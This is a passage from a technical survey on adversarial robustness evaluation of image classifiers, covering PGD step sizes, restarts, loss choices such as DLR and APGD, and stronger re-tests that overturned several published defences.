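The standard test of a defence on ImageNet is now whether an attack can cause any wrong label. The public RobustBench leaderboard uses this criterion at 4/255, as does the 2026 comparison of PGD with AutoAttack described earlier.

*Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) tests whether targets also help attackers who see only a network's outputs. On two robust ImageNet networks from RobustBench, it ran two such attacks in three versions: untargeted, aimed at a class supplied in advance, and aimed at a class selected early in the search. One attack succeeded on 22% to 28% of images and the other on 56% to 70%, with no significant difference between the versions. On the larger network, the three versions failed on 22, 21 and 21 images, which were nearly the same ones each time. The paper concludes that no choice of target can make an attack succeed on an infeasible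 image. With 50 images, though, only a large difference would have been significant, and a failed search with limited queries does not prove that an image has no adversarial example.

Papers that introduce attacks still report success rates for chosen targets, following the original advice that this is the better measure of an attack. *Dual-Flow* (2025) does so on 1,000 ImageNet-style images from a 2017 competition. *GSBA$^K$* (2025) reports both targeted and untargeted success rates on robust ImageNet classifiers, but its targeted attacks may make changes four times as large as its untargeted ones and use up to 40,000 queries instead of 30,000. The difference between the two success rates therefore doesn't measure the effect of the goal alone.

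Results in *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* show that a low targeted success rate can be weak evidence of robustness. The paper tested two earlier attacks that prepare their images on one network and then try them on another. Against a network trained to resist small pixel changes, they hit the chosen class 0.07% and 0.01% of the time, averaged over 800 target classes. An attack with no effect could score up to about 0.1%, because the network's label for an image will occasionally match the target anyway. These rates show that the two attacks failed to steer the network, but they don't set a useful upper limit on how often a stronger attack could make it err.

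## How steps, step size, restarts and loss change the result

Two evaluators can attack the same model on the same images, with the same radius and goal, and report different accuracies, because PGD requires them to choose the number of steps, the step size, the number of restarts, the surrogate loss and the optimiser (the rule that turns a gradient into a move). With 1,000 gradient evaluations per image, a published TRADES model had an accuracy of 56.43% under one set of choices and 54.05% under another. On models with misleading gradients, changing the loss can lower the measured accuracy by tens of percentage points.

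### How far the attack can travel

When PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, each step moves a pixel value by at most the step size $\alpha$, so $K$ steps move it by at most $K\alpha$. The allowed range is $2\varepsilon$ wide, from $\varepsilon$ below the original value to $\varepsilon$ above it. An attack therefore needs at least $2\varepsilon/\alpha$ steps to move a pixel value from one end of this range to the other.

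Ten steps of ε/20 move a pixel value by at most ε/2, so an attack that starts from the unaltered image can use only half of the radius ε. At a radius of 8 units, for example, each step is 0.4 units long and the whole run covers at most 4 units. Random starting points don't solve the problem, because a pixel value that needs to reach the upper end of the range gets there only if it starts in the top quarter. About three quarters of such values stop short.

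The effect of too small a step size is easy to calculate on a linear model, where the worst input has every pixel value at one end of its range. Ten steps of ε/20 from the unaltered image achieve half of the largest possible rise in a logit difference. From random starting points they achieve about 44% on average, because some pixel values begin on the wrong side. Although every step goes in the right direction, the attack behaves as if the radius were less than half as large, so the measured accuracy is too high.

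Some common settings let an attack move barely far enough to cross the allowed range, which is 2ε wide. The training attack of Mądry and colleagues falls slightly short, since its seven steps of 2 units cover 14 of the 16 units in the range. In the tests by Qin and colleagues, the common 20-step attack took steps of ε/10, exactly enough to cross the range once. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used 20 steps of 0.15ε in most of its experiments, enough to cross it one and a half times.

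An attack needs at least enough steps for every pixel value to cross the allowed range once. It may need more, because a pixel's gradient can change sign as the other pixels change, and moving the value back uses up steps. This is one reason accuracy can keep falling long after every pixel value could have crossed the range. Accuracy for the ImageNet denoising network, for example, levelled off only after about 1,000 steps.

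### Steps that are too large

A large step crosses the range quickly, but it can jump over the place where the model makes an error. Suppose that only one pixel value matters, that $d$ is its change in units, and that the margin loss is

$$\hat L_{\text{margin}}=0.2-0.3\,|d-3|$$

The model makes an error when the loss is positive, which happens for $d$ between about 2.3 and 3.7. An attack with a step size of 2 that starts from the unaltered image moves to $d = 2$, then alternates between $d = 4$ and $d = 2$. The loss is −0.1 at both points, so 1,000 steps achieve no more than two. If the evaluator then halves the step size to 1, the next step reaches $d = 3$, where the loss is +0.2 and the model is wrong.

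A new starting point can also help. From $d=1$, a step of 2 leads straight to 3, and with random starting points about two thirds of runs succeed. So the same failure can look like a problem with the step size or with the number of restarts, and adding steps alone will not fix it.

A falling schedule uses large steps early and small ones late. Gowal and colleagues usually begin tuning with a step size of 0.1, which they divide by ten after half of the steps and again after three quarters. Their pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a step of 0.1 is about 25 units on the 0-to-255 scale, more than the full 16-unit range allowed by a perturbation limit of 8/255. A single step in the first half of the search can move a pixel value from one end of that range to the other. In the last quarter, each step is only about a quarter of a unit.

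They combine this schedule with Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of each pixel's gradient and its square. A pixel value moves by about the full step size when successive gradients are similar, and by less when they keep changing sign. Gowal and colleagues found that Adam gave the most consistent results and depended less on the step size than the gradient's sign alone did. Using the sign was more efficient on some models, such as those with sigmoid activations, which flatten out for large inputs. Qin and colleagues also found Adam stronger, and a falling step size helped them most on models with masked gradients.

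The most popular settings use the sign of the gradient, the cross-entropy loss and a fixed step of around ε/10. Over a year of tests on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and two digit-image datasets, Gowal and colleagues found these settings reasonable but never the best. They warn that their own starting values also need tuning for each model.

### A step size that responds to progress

A schedule fixed in advance may shrink the steps too early on one image and too late on another. Automatic PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein introduced together with AutoAttack, decides from the progress of each search. It starts with a step size of 2ε, enough to cross the whole range at once. At certain checkpoints it halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

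- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The algorithm did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

The second condition detects cycles. A search can climb for several steps, fall back in one and climb again, so that most steps raise the loss but the search makes no overall progress. After each halving, APGD returns to the best point found so far, since small steps are most useful near a promising input. It also uses momentum, combining three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move.

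In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The first two are 19 steps apart, and the algorithm halves the step size at the second if 14 or fewer of those steps raised the loss. At a radius of 8 units, the step size can fall from 16 units to a sixteenth of a unit. The checkpoints are fixed fractions of the run, so a longer run spends more steps exploring with a large step size. Its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher.

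Croce and Hein first compared APGD with fixed step sizes on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 models from Mądry and colleagues and from TRADES. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at each of seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. At every step size, its loss tended to level off below the value that APGD reached. APGD achieved the highest loss at every run length from 25 to 1,000 steps, and almost always lowered the models' accuracy the most.

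A broader test ran every attack on 43 models with 100 steps and five restarts. It compared APGD with fixed-step PGD, with and without momentum, at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. APGD beat the best of these six versions on 32 models with the cross-entropy loss and on 37 with the margin loss. The comparison favours fixed-step PGD, because its best version was picked for each model after the results were known.

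The models on which APGD lost were mostly those where a step size of 2ε worked best. On most other models, that step size did much worse than the smaller ones. Croce and Hein attribute these cases to gradient masking. When the gradient is unreliable, a search with such large steps behaves much like a random search, which may find errors that smaller gradient steps miss.

### When restarts help

A restart can change the result only on images where the starting point decides the outcome. If a single run has probability $q$ of finding an error on an image, then $R$ runs all miss it with probability

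$$(1-q)^R$$

If each run has a $q=50\%$ chance of finding an error, five runs miss it only 3% of the time. With $q=1\%$, 20 runs miss it 82% of the time and 180 runs miss it 16% of the time. The first few restarts therefore find most of the errors that restarts can find with a reasonable amount of compute. Even when further restarts stop lowering the accuracy, there may be errors left that almost no starting point leads to.

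Restarts help little when every run fails for the same reason. If each run is too short to reach a misclassified input, or if the gradient is zero throughout the range, $q$ stays close to zero from any starting point. The evaluator then has to change the step size or the loss.

With a fixed amount of computation, more restarts leave fewer steps for each run. Gowal and colleagues know of no general rule for the best split. They suggest tuning the optimiser, the loss and the step size with a single run, then using the remaining computation for restarts. Carlini and colleagues note that earlier work found at least ten random starting points effective. A very large number of restarts can waste computation. On the 106-layer CIFAR-10 network of Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 1,000 restarts of 100 steps were slightly weaker than 20 restarts of 200 steps.

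### Cross-entropy on confident models

On a very confident model, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is tiny. An attack that uses only the sign of the gradient can still use tiny values, but if the computer rounds the gradient for a pixel to exactly zero, it has no sign and the attack leaves that pixel unchanged.

Suppose the correct class leads every other class by 110 logits. Each wrong class then has a probability of about $e^{-110}$, or $10^{-48}$. The smallest positive number in single-precision arithmetic, which most neural networks use, is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores each wrong class's probability as 0 and the correct class's as 1, and the gradient becomes zero. If the evaluator divides all the logits by 10, the lead falls to 11 and each wrong class has a probability of about 0.00002, which is large enough to give the gradient a usable sign.

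The margin loss avoids this particular failure because its gradient, $\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_y$, contains no probabilities. But its size still depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient as well. Croce and Hein removed the dependence with the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) loss:

$$\hat L_{\text{DLR}}=\frac{\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

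Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits, and the numerator is the margin loss. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive constant doesn't change the loss, because the constant cancels. Adding the same number to all of them doesn't change it either, because the number drops out of both differences. For example, if the correct class has a logit of 2.0 and two wrong classes have logits of 1.5 and 1.0, the loss is −0.5/1.0 = −0.5. With logits of 200, 150 and 100, it is −50/100 = −0.5.

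For a correctly classified image, the DLR loss lies between −1 and 0, and it becomes positive only when the model makes an error. The denominator also steers the search towards inputs where the second-highest logit is close to the top one and well above the third, so that one incorrect class is close to becoming the prediction.

A targeted version needs a different denominator. If the target $t$ happened to rank third, the numerator would be the original denominator with its sign reversed, and the loss would stay at −1 whatever the attack did. Croce and Hein therefore use

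$$\hat L_{\text{DLR},t}=\frac{z_t-z_y}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}$$

The table compares the accuracy of five of their CIFAR-10 models under untargeted APGD with two different losses, using 100 steps per run. The DLR attack had five restarts, while the cross-entropy attack had none. The radius was 0.031 for the TRADES model and the model with large logits, and 8/255 for the rest.

| Model | Clean | Cross-entropy | DLR |
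|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 46.03% |
| Local linearity regularizer (LLR), Qin and colleagues | 86.28% | 55.70% | 55.46% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 55.28% | 54.04% |
| Model with very large logits | 81.30% | 79.67% | 44.50% |
| ResNet-110 without adversarial training | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.49% |

The choice of loss matters little on the first three models, and on the Mądry model cross-entropy was the stronger loss even without restarts. On the last two models, the choice of loss determines whether the model looks robust. An evaluator who used only cross-entropy would have ranked the ResNet-110 far above all the others, although almost none of its predictions survive attack.

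On average over the 43 models, changing the loss had a larger effect than changing the step size. Switching from cross-entropy to the DLR loss lowered the average accuracy under APGD from 54.00% to 48.53%. Switching from a good fixed step size (ε/4, with momentum) to the automatic one lowered it by 0.84 points with cross-entropy and 1.94 points with DLR. Most of the loss effect comes from a minority of models with very large gaps between the two losses, so these averages are a poor guide to the effect on a typical model.

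The margin loss came close to DLR, with an average of 49.46%. On individual models it was up to 21 points worse and never more than 5 points better, so DLR is the safer choice for an untested model. DLR still fails on models whose output jumps as the input changes. Cross-entropy has one advantage against models with random components. Such a model may return to the right answer on the next try, and raising the cross-entropy keeps lowering its confidence in the correct class after the first error.

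### The same TRADES model with different settings

The TRADES developers published a CIFAR-10 model, invited others to attack it and listed the results. According to Ecosyste.ms' *TRADES (TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization)*, which holds a copy of the project's page, the model's accuracy was 61.06% after a single large step, 56.61% after 20 steps and 56.43% after 1,000 steps. Gowal and colleagues quote the last figure as 56.53%, probably a misprint, since Croce and Hein also give 56.43%. *Towards Fast Training of More Robust Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives 56.4%, in a column whose label indicates 1,000 steps on the cross-entropy loss.

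The table sets these results beside later attacks on the same model. All are untargeted, and the radius is 0.031 throughout.

| Attack | Search | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, original list | 20 steps | 20 | 56.61% |
| PGD, original list | 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 56.43% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 100 steps | 100 | 55.28% |
| APGD, DLR loss | 5 runs of 100 steps | 500 | 54.04% |
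| PGD, tuned by Gowal and colleagues | 20 runs of 50 steps | 1,000 | 54.05% |
| PGD, tuned by Gowal and colleagues | 180 runs of 1,000 steps | 180,000 | 53.70% |

Going from 20 to 1,000 steps on the original list changed the outcome for 18 of the 10,000 images. Gowal and colleagues also used 1,000 gradients but broke 238 more images. They made 20 short runs from different starting points instead of one long run, and chose the optimiser, step size and loss by grid search, which tries many combinations and keeps the best. The 2.38-point improvement therefore combines the effects of several changes.

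The two APGD results help to separate these factors. With cross-entropy and a tenth of the gradients, APGD left accuracy 1.15 points lower than the 1,000-step attack did. Much of that gain presumably comes from better step sizes and momentum. Switching to the DLR loss and adding restarts lowered accuracy by another 1.24 points, almost exactly matching the tuned attack. On this model, the update rule seems to matter about as much as the loss and starting points together.

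More computation strengthened the attack little once its settings were tuned. Gowal and colleagues used 180 times as many gradients and lowered the accuracy by 0.35 points.

Tuning the attack made less difference on two models published by Mądry and colleagues. On the CIFAR-10 model, ten runs of 20 steps left accuracy at 45.21% with the original settings and 45.18% with tuned ones, a difference of three images. On the MNIST model, 50 runs of 100 steps left it at 89.62% and 89.03%. Both original attacks already used many restarts, which may explain the smaller effect. An evaluator could not have told from the original figures that the TRADES result was more than two points too high while the Mądry result was almost unaffected.

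### Some defences lose more than others

Tests by Qin and colleagues show that weak settings distort comparisons because they raise some models' accuracy more than others'. The table gives results for two versions of Wide-ResNet-28-8 at ε = 8/255. The common 20-step attack takes fixed steps of ε/10 along the sign of the gradient. The strong untargeted attack uses Adam, a falling step size and 20 restarts of 200 steps.

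| Training method | Common 20-step attack | Strong untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 56.76% | 53.96% |
| LLR | 54.24% | 52.99% |

Adversarial training leads by 2.52 points under the common attack but by 0.97 points under the strong untargeted attack. Changing the settings alone cut its lead by more than half, and changing the attack's goal then reversed the order.

The same pattern appears in all 12 CIFAR-10 networks in the paper's main comparison. Replacing the common attack with the strong untargeted one lowered accuracy by 2.68 to 3.98 points on the four networks with ordinary adversarial training, but by only 0.89 to 1.72 points on the eight trained with TRADES, CURE or LLR. Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence can overfit to the attack used in training, in which case testing with a similar attack overstates its robustness. This might explain part of the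 difference, although the TRADES networks were also trained on attacked images and lost much less accuracy.

Qin and colleagues also plotted accuracy for these two versions as the attack grew stronger, with more steps and restarts. Adversarial training fell from 54.43% to 48.79%, a drop of 5.64 points, and LLR fell from 53.32% to 51.14%. Most of the drop comes from the switch to multi-targeted attacks at the strong end of the curves, rather than from the added steps and restarts. The strong untargeted attack had lowered accuracy from the start of the curves by only about 0.5 points for adversarial training and 0.3 for LLR. On ImageNet at 4/255, where every attack on the curve was untargeted, LLR stayed well ahead of adversarial training and finished at 47.20% against 39.70%.

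### Training with one or two steps

The number of steps also matters during training, where developers often save time by using only a few steps to attack the images. The CIFAR-10 networks that Qin and colleagues trained on one- or two-step attacks lost all their accuracy under a strong attack. The short search was only part of the cause, as they showed by training pairs of networks with the same number of steps but different search objectives. The objective was a high loss in adversarial training and a large departure from linearity in LLR.

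| Training method | Steps | Clean | Strong untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1 | 88.45% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 2 | 76.63% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| LLR | 1 | 93.03% | 1.80% | 1.60% |
| LLR | 2 | 90.46% | 46.47% | 44.50% |

In the example Qin and colleagues plotted, the loss around an image was jagged after adversarial training with one or two steps and smooth after LLR training. Two steps were enough for LLR to work, but with one step even LLR gave almost no robustness.

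Two-step adversarial training may not always fail so badly. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2019) compared a CIFAR-10 model trained with seven steps of 2 units to one trained with two steps of 8 units, and found them about equally robust under several white-box attacks. Two steps of 8 units can cross the entire range at a radius of 8, which might explain the different outcome, though the experiments differ in other ways too. The evidence is also weaker because AutoAttack later cut the accuracy that the paper had reported for its own defences by about half or more.

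### Checking that the attack has converged

An evaluator can test an attack even without a stronger one to compare it with. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the number of successes against the number of steps, at least for a few images, and adding steps until the curve levels off. As a further test, doubling the number of steps should not produce more successes.

The number of steps needed grows with the radius and shrinks as the step size grows. "On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" says white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet should converge within 100 or 1,000 steps at a radius of 8/255 with steps of 1 unit, but it cites a case that needed a million. It argues that there is little reason to stop early, since hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000. Adversarial logit pairing, for example, failed as a defence when others ran more steps.

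Several of their other checks concern the remaining settings:

- The loss should move in the attacker's favour at nearly every step. If it does not, a smaller step size may help.
- A larger radius should always produce more successes, and at a very large radius the model should do no better than guessing.
- Random noise should not find errors that the attack misses. They suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images.
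- The evaluator should vary the step size and the other settings, and report the values used and how they were chosen.

The TRADES model shows why the doubling test is not enough by itself. Going from 20 to 1,000 steps lowered its accuracy by only 0.18 points, so the attack would have appeared to have converged, but better settings fooled the model on hundreds more images. A flat curve shows only that the search has stopped making progress with that loss and those step sizes.

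In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) attacked small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale pictures of clothing, using 20 steps of size ε/4. The loss levelled off before the last step at both radii tested. Adversarially trained models had similar average loss curves even when their accuracy under attack differed substantially. The shape of a loss curve is therefore a poor guide to a model's robustness, at least for these simple images and small networks.

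### Shortened attacks in 2026

Strong attacks on large models take a lot of compute, so some researchers still shorten them. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) tested several leading RobustBench models with a reduced version of AutoAttack. It used 40 steps per run instead of the standard 100 and left out FAB, an attack that searches for the smallest change that causes an error. Wang argues that more steps add little because attacks usually break vulnerable images early, but accepts that the shorter attack misses some borderline images. The measured accuracies were about 0.5 percentage points higher than those on the leaderboard.

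That difference doesn't isolate the effect of 60 more steps, because Wang also used only a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images. For a model with about 70% accuracy, sampling alone could easily shift the result by 0.8 points. Wang tested every model on the same images, so an easier selection would have raised all their scores.

Wang used the shortened attack to measure the benefit of a new final layer, which raised adversarial accuracy by 1.6 to 5.6 points on four CIFAR-10 models and by as little as 0.4 points on CIFAR-100. Wang considers these comparisons fair because every model faced the same settings, but identical settings can favour one kind of model. The common 20-step attack, for example, overstated the robustness of adversarial training more than that of LLR. The risk is greater here because the new layer assigns images to classes in abrupt jumps, which mask gradients. Wang therefore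 also attacked smoother substitutes for the model, but a longer attack could still reduce or remove the smallest gains.

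## Published defences tested again with stronger attacks

Weak attack settings usually overstate the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model by a few percentage points. On some other published defences, a better attack has removed nearly all of the claimed accuracy. Researchers find these gaps by attacking a defence that someone else has published and comparing the new accuracy with the original figure.

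### Adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet

Adversarial logit pairing, the ImageNet defence from 2018, penalises a network for giving different logits to an image and its attacked version. It adds this term to the training loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|z(x_i)-z(\tilde x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $m$ is the number of images in a training batch, $\tilde x_i$ is the attacked version of image $x_i$, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy with the penalty and 3.9% with adversarial training alone. Both figures are the lowest accuracies over eight kinds of attack, which aimed at a random label or the least likely one.

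These attacks took at most ten steps of at most 2 units each, too few to cross the 32-unit range at 16/255.

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye started from the evaluation code released by Kannan's group. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default 20 to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. They then wrote their own PGD implementation and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. With random targets and a perturbation limit of 16/255, the network classified 0.6% of images correctly and gave 98.6% of them the target label. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

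Random-targeted attacks succeeded on only 38% of images for the denoising network at this radius, but with enough steps, they could make the logit-pairing network predict almost any target label. The random-target convention therefore explains little of the original 27.9%.

Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual test images, moving each image along the sign of the gradient and along a random direction. Around some images the loss surface was bumpier than on an ordinary network, and the loss was lower close to the image. Such a surface slows an attack. On nearly every image the attack needed more steps than on an ordinary network, but it eventually succeeded, and at 16/255 both networks had an accuracy of roughly 0%.

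Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence, and said their published figures came from different models, which they had not released and were still investigating. The published 27.9% was for an Inception network, while the released model was a residual network, so the re-test did not directly test the model behind the claim. But the original ten-step attacks are poor evidence for the 27.9% figure, whichever model they were run on.

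### Logit pairing and gradient masking

The released model had also been trained to classify only unaltered images, although Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining the penalty with adversarial training. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested that combination in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, along with two methods from Kannan and colleagues' paper that take less computation because they need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two randomly chosen unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits.

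The table shows their results for untargeted PGD on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at 16/255, twice the usual radius. "Half" means half of the training images were attacked.

| Training method | Clean | 10 steps of 2 units | 400 steps of 4 units | 100 restarts of 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial logit pairing alone | 71.5% | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
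| Adversarial training, half | 73.8% | 18.6% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| The same with adversarial logit pairing | 70.4% | 21.8% | 11.5% | 10.5% |
| Adversarial training, all images | 65.7% | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| The same with adversarial logit pairing | 65.7% | 19.0% | 8.1% | 6.4% |

Logit squeezing has the highest accuracy under the ten-step attack and the lowest under the strongest one. This may be because the loss surfaces can contain many local maxima, where a gradient search stalls. On MNIST, Mosbach and colleagues restarted PGD 10,000 times on single images and found that, for some images, only a few starting points led to an error. With that many restarts and larger steps, the accuracy of logit squeezing on MNIST fell from 70.6% to 5.0%.

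SPSA, which doesn't compute gradients, beat default PGD, a result that is the usual warning sign of gradient masking. Logit squeezing's accuracy on MNIST was 54.1% under SPSA, compared with 70.6% under default PGD. The SPSA figure was still almost fifty points too high, so the attack revealed the masking but greatly underestimated its extent.

Adversarial logit pairing held up better than the methods that need less computation. Under the strongest attack in the table, it raised accuracy by 3.2 points when added to training in which half the images were attacked, but slightly lowered it when added to training on attacked images only. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes and smaller images, the gains were 4.1 and 0.2 points. These tests used random targets, and accuracy fell from 31.8% to 3.6% for a model that Kannan and colleagues had released for this dataset.

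Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining gains were real or came from a distorted loss surface that still hindered their attack. Either way, the gains are far smaller than the 24 points that Kannan and colleagues reported on ImageNet.

### Why an attack must fit the defence

More steps and restarts were enough to reveal the weakness of logit pairing, but they fail against some defences because the attack maximises the wrong loss or follows a useless gradient. An evaluator then needs an adaptive attack, one designed for a particular defence.

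In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences from three leading machine learning conferences. Nearly all of the original papers had included an adaptive attack, but many had reused attacks designed for earlier defences without changing them enough. The new attacks used only known techniques and substantially weakened all thirteen defences. The developers of twelve defences acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and the developers of the other did not respond.

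Five of their CIFAR-10 results show how differently attacks can go wrong. The radius is 8/255 or the nearly equal 0.031.

| Defence | Earlier attack | Adaptive attack | Problem with the earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | The model's outputs jump, so each gradient is valid only over a tiny distance |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Rounding errors spoil the gradient |
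| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss | 24% | Under 0.5% | The loss does not match how the model chooses a class |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | Each gradient reflects only one random change to the image |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% | The loss can rise without bringing an error closer |

Fitting the attack to the defence with error-correcting codes lowered the defence's accuracy more than strengthening the attack did. The defence combines several networks, and its code applied operations that cancel out mathematically but are numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues repaired the gradient by removing these operations and switching to a margin loss, which cut the accuracy from 57% to below 20%. They then targeted all nine wrong labels, ran each search five times and kept any error found along the way, which brought the accuracy below 5%.

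The attacks used in training can have the same faults as those used in evaluation. ME-Net hides random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. With adversarial training, it kept 32% accuracy under attack, while the same kind of network reached more than 40% with adversarial training alone. The training attack had not averaged over the random hiding of pixels, so it probably gave the network examples that were too weak. k-winners-take-all lost almost all of its accuracy under attack.

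The failure of all thirteen defences doesn't mean that every published defence would fail, because Tramèr and colleagues picked papers that illustrated different ideas and were sceptical of several at first sight. For example, they chose k-winners-take-all because it masks gradients on purpose. They published the results for every defence they selected, so they left out no failed attacks. They also warned that a broken defence may contain a useful idea, which another version could turn into real robustness.

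### A fall from 55% to 37%

Tramèr and colleagues did not expect to break asymmetrical adversarial training. They wrote that its developers "seemed to have done everything right".

The defence trains a separate detector network for each class. The detector for cats should give a high score to cats and a low score to everything else, including attacked images of other classes. One version, called the generative classifier, predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score $h_i(x)$, and rejects the image if that score is too low. An attack therefore has to make the detector for a wrong class give the highest score, and that score must be high enough to avoid rejection. The test used a threshold at which the defence wrongly rejects 5% of unaltered images.

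The developers had designed their own adaptive attack, which maximised the highest score among the wrong classes:

$$\max_{i\neq y}h_i(x+\delta)$$

This loss ignores the score of the correct class. Suppose the correct class's detector gives 6 and the best wrong one gives 4. If a change to the image raises the scores to 9 and 7, the loss rises from 4 to 7, but the prediction is still correct. A search could therefore find the highest possible loss and still miss an adversarial example.

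Tramèr and colleagues replaced it with a loss for one target class $t$ at a time:

$$h_t(x+\delta)-\max_{i\neq t}h_i(x+\delta)$$

In the example, this difference stays at −2, so raising both scores equally doesn't count as progress. Once the target is safely ahead, the attack raises only the target's score, to avoid rejection. Running 100 steps of PGD for each of the nine wrong classes reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%, which is below what ordinary adversarial training achieves.

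A fixed target helps here because the attack must both change the prediction and pass the matching detector. If the leading wrong class changes during an untargeted search, progress against one detector is lost. But the new attack changed both the loss and the goal, so the 18-point drop cannot be attributed to multi-targeting alone. An untargeted attack that compared the highest wrong-class score with the correct-class score would also have fixed the flaw in the example.

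Tramèr and colleagues gave several reasons for stopping at 37%. Doubling the steps to 200 and using 10 restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point. The defence is a set of ordinary networks with no obvious source of gradient masking, and the attack is simple, which makes coding mistakes and wasted effort less likely. An unlimited attack on the detectors also produces recognisable pictures of the target class, as it does with other robust models.

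More steps and restarts had little effect, which is useful evidence, but only for this loss. The recognisable pictures are weaker evidence, as the next case shows. Tramèr and colleagues thought a much lower figure was unlikely and left trying to reach one as an exercise for readers.

### A re-test that needed its own correction

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, claimed about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without adversarial training, and about 78% with it, against the standard attack suite, AutoAttack. The defence shows a network several copies of the image at different resolutions, with random noise and small shifts. It also combines separate predictions from many of the network's layers using a rule called CrossMax. The rule rescales the layers' scores and uses the median or third-highest score for each class, so that a single fooled layer cannot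 decide the result.

As another argument for robustness, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model will be robust if attacks on it are interpretable. When they attacked their model, the changes to the image often looked like the target class.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first checked whether the original attack could find adversarial examples known to exist. They replaced the model's last layer with one trained so that every test input had an adversarial example nearby, but the attack found it only 60% of the time. This check is more informative than adding attack steps because the evaluator knows there is an adversarial example to find.

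They then built up a stronger attack in stages. They trained the models with the released code because the larger models used for the 72% result were not public. Each row of the table except the last two adds a change to the attack in the row above.

| Attack, on 100 images at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
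| Attacked images made on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Further tuning, including a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Separate attack based on automatic PGD | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Both attacks together | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The stages give only a rough idea of what each change contributed, because their order affects each share and the last stage combines several changes. On CIFAR-10, the largest drop came from searching for adversarial images on a copy of the model that took a plain average of the layers' predictions. Those images also fooled the real model, so CrossMax had been keeping gradient-based search from finding such errors.

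Two groups developed the attacks separately before working together, and their results differ by less than three points. This makes a lucky result or a coding error less likely, although both attacks bypass CrossMax in the same way. With 100 images, the sampling error is about three points at 11% and five at 62%, far too small to explain the drop.

An earlier version of the re-test wrongly reported an accuracy close to zero. Its attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the 8-unit limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160 units. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) found changes of nearly 16 units after two rounds and 24 after three.

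An attack gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy only if it stays inside the allowed range. An attack that exceeds the limit can make a defence look less robust than it is. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake, thanked Fort and published the corrected figures above. They now save the attacked images to disk and check them with a separate program, which also runs them through the original defence.

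Fort also objected that the re-test used a weaker demonstration model. On a stronger version that used all 54 layers of its network, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 with a correctly limited attack. This shows that the accuracy depends on the version of the defence. It doesn't support the original 48%, because Fort gave no evidence that this attack was as strong as the corrected one.

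Another objection is that a label counted as an error may match what people see in the attacked image. Fort showed a lecture audience two attacked images, one of a house and one of the sea, with a short list of possible labels. Most people chose the same wrong labels as the model, road and mountain. Qin and colleagues had raised a similar doubt about attacks at 16/255 on ImageNet, which may alter what the picture seems to show. Two images are too few to show how often this happens, and only some of the changes looked meaningful in the attacked images that Zhang and colleagues inspected. Interpretable changes can evidently occur at an accuracy of 11%, which contradicts the original argument that they are a sign of robustness.

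### Purification defences in 2025 and 2026

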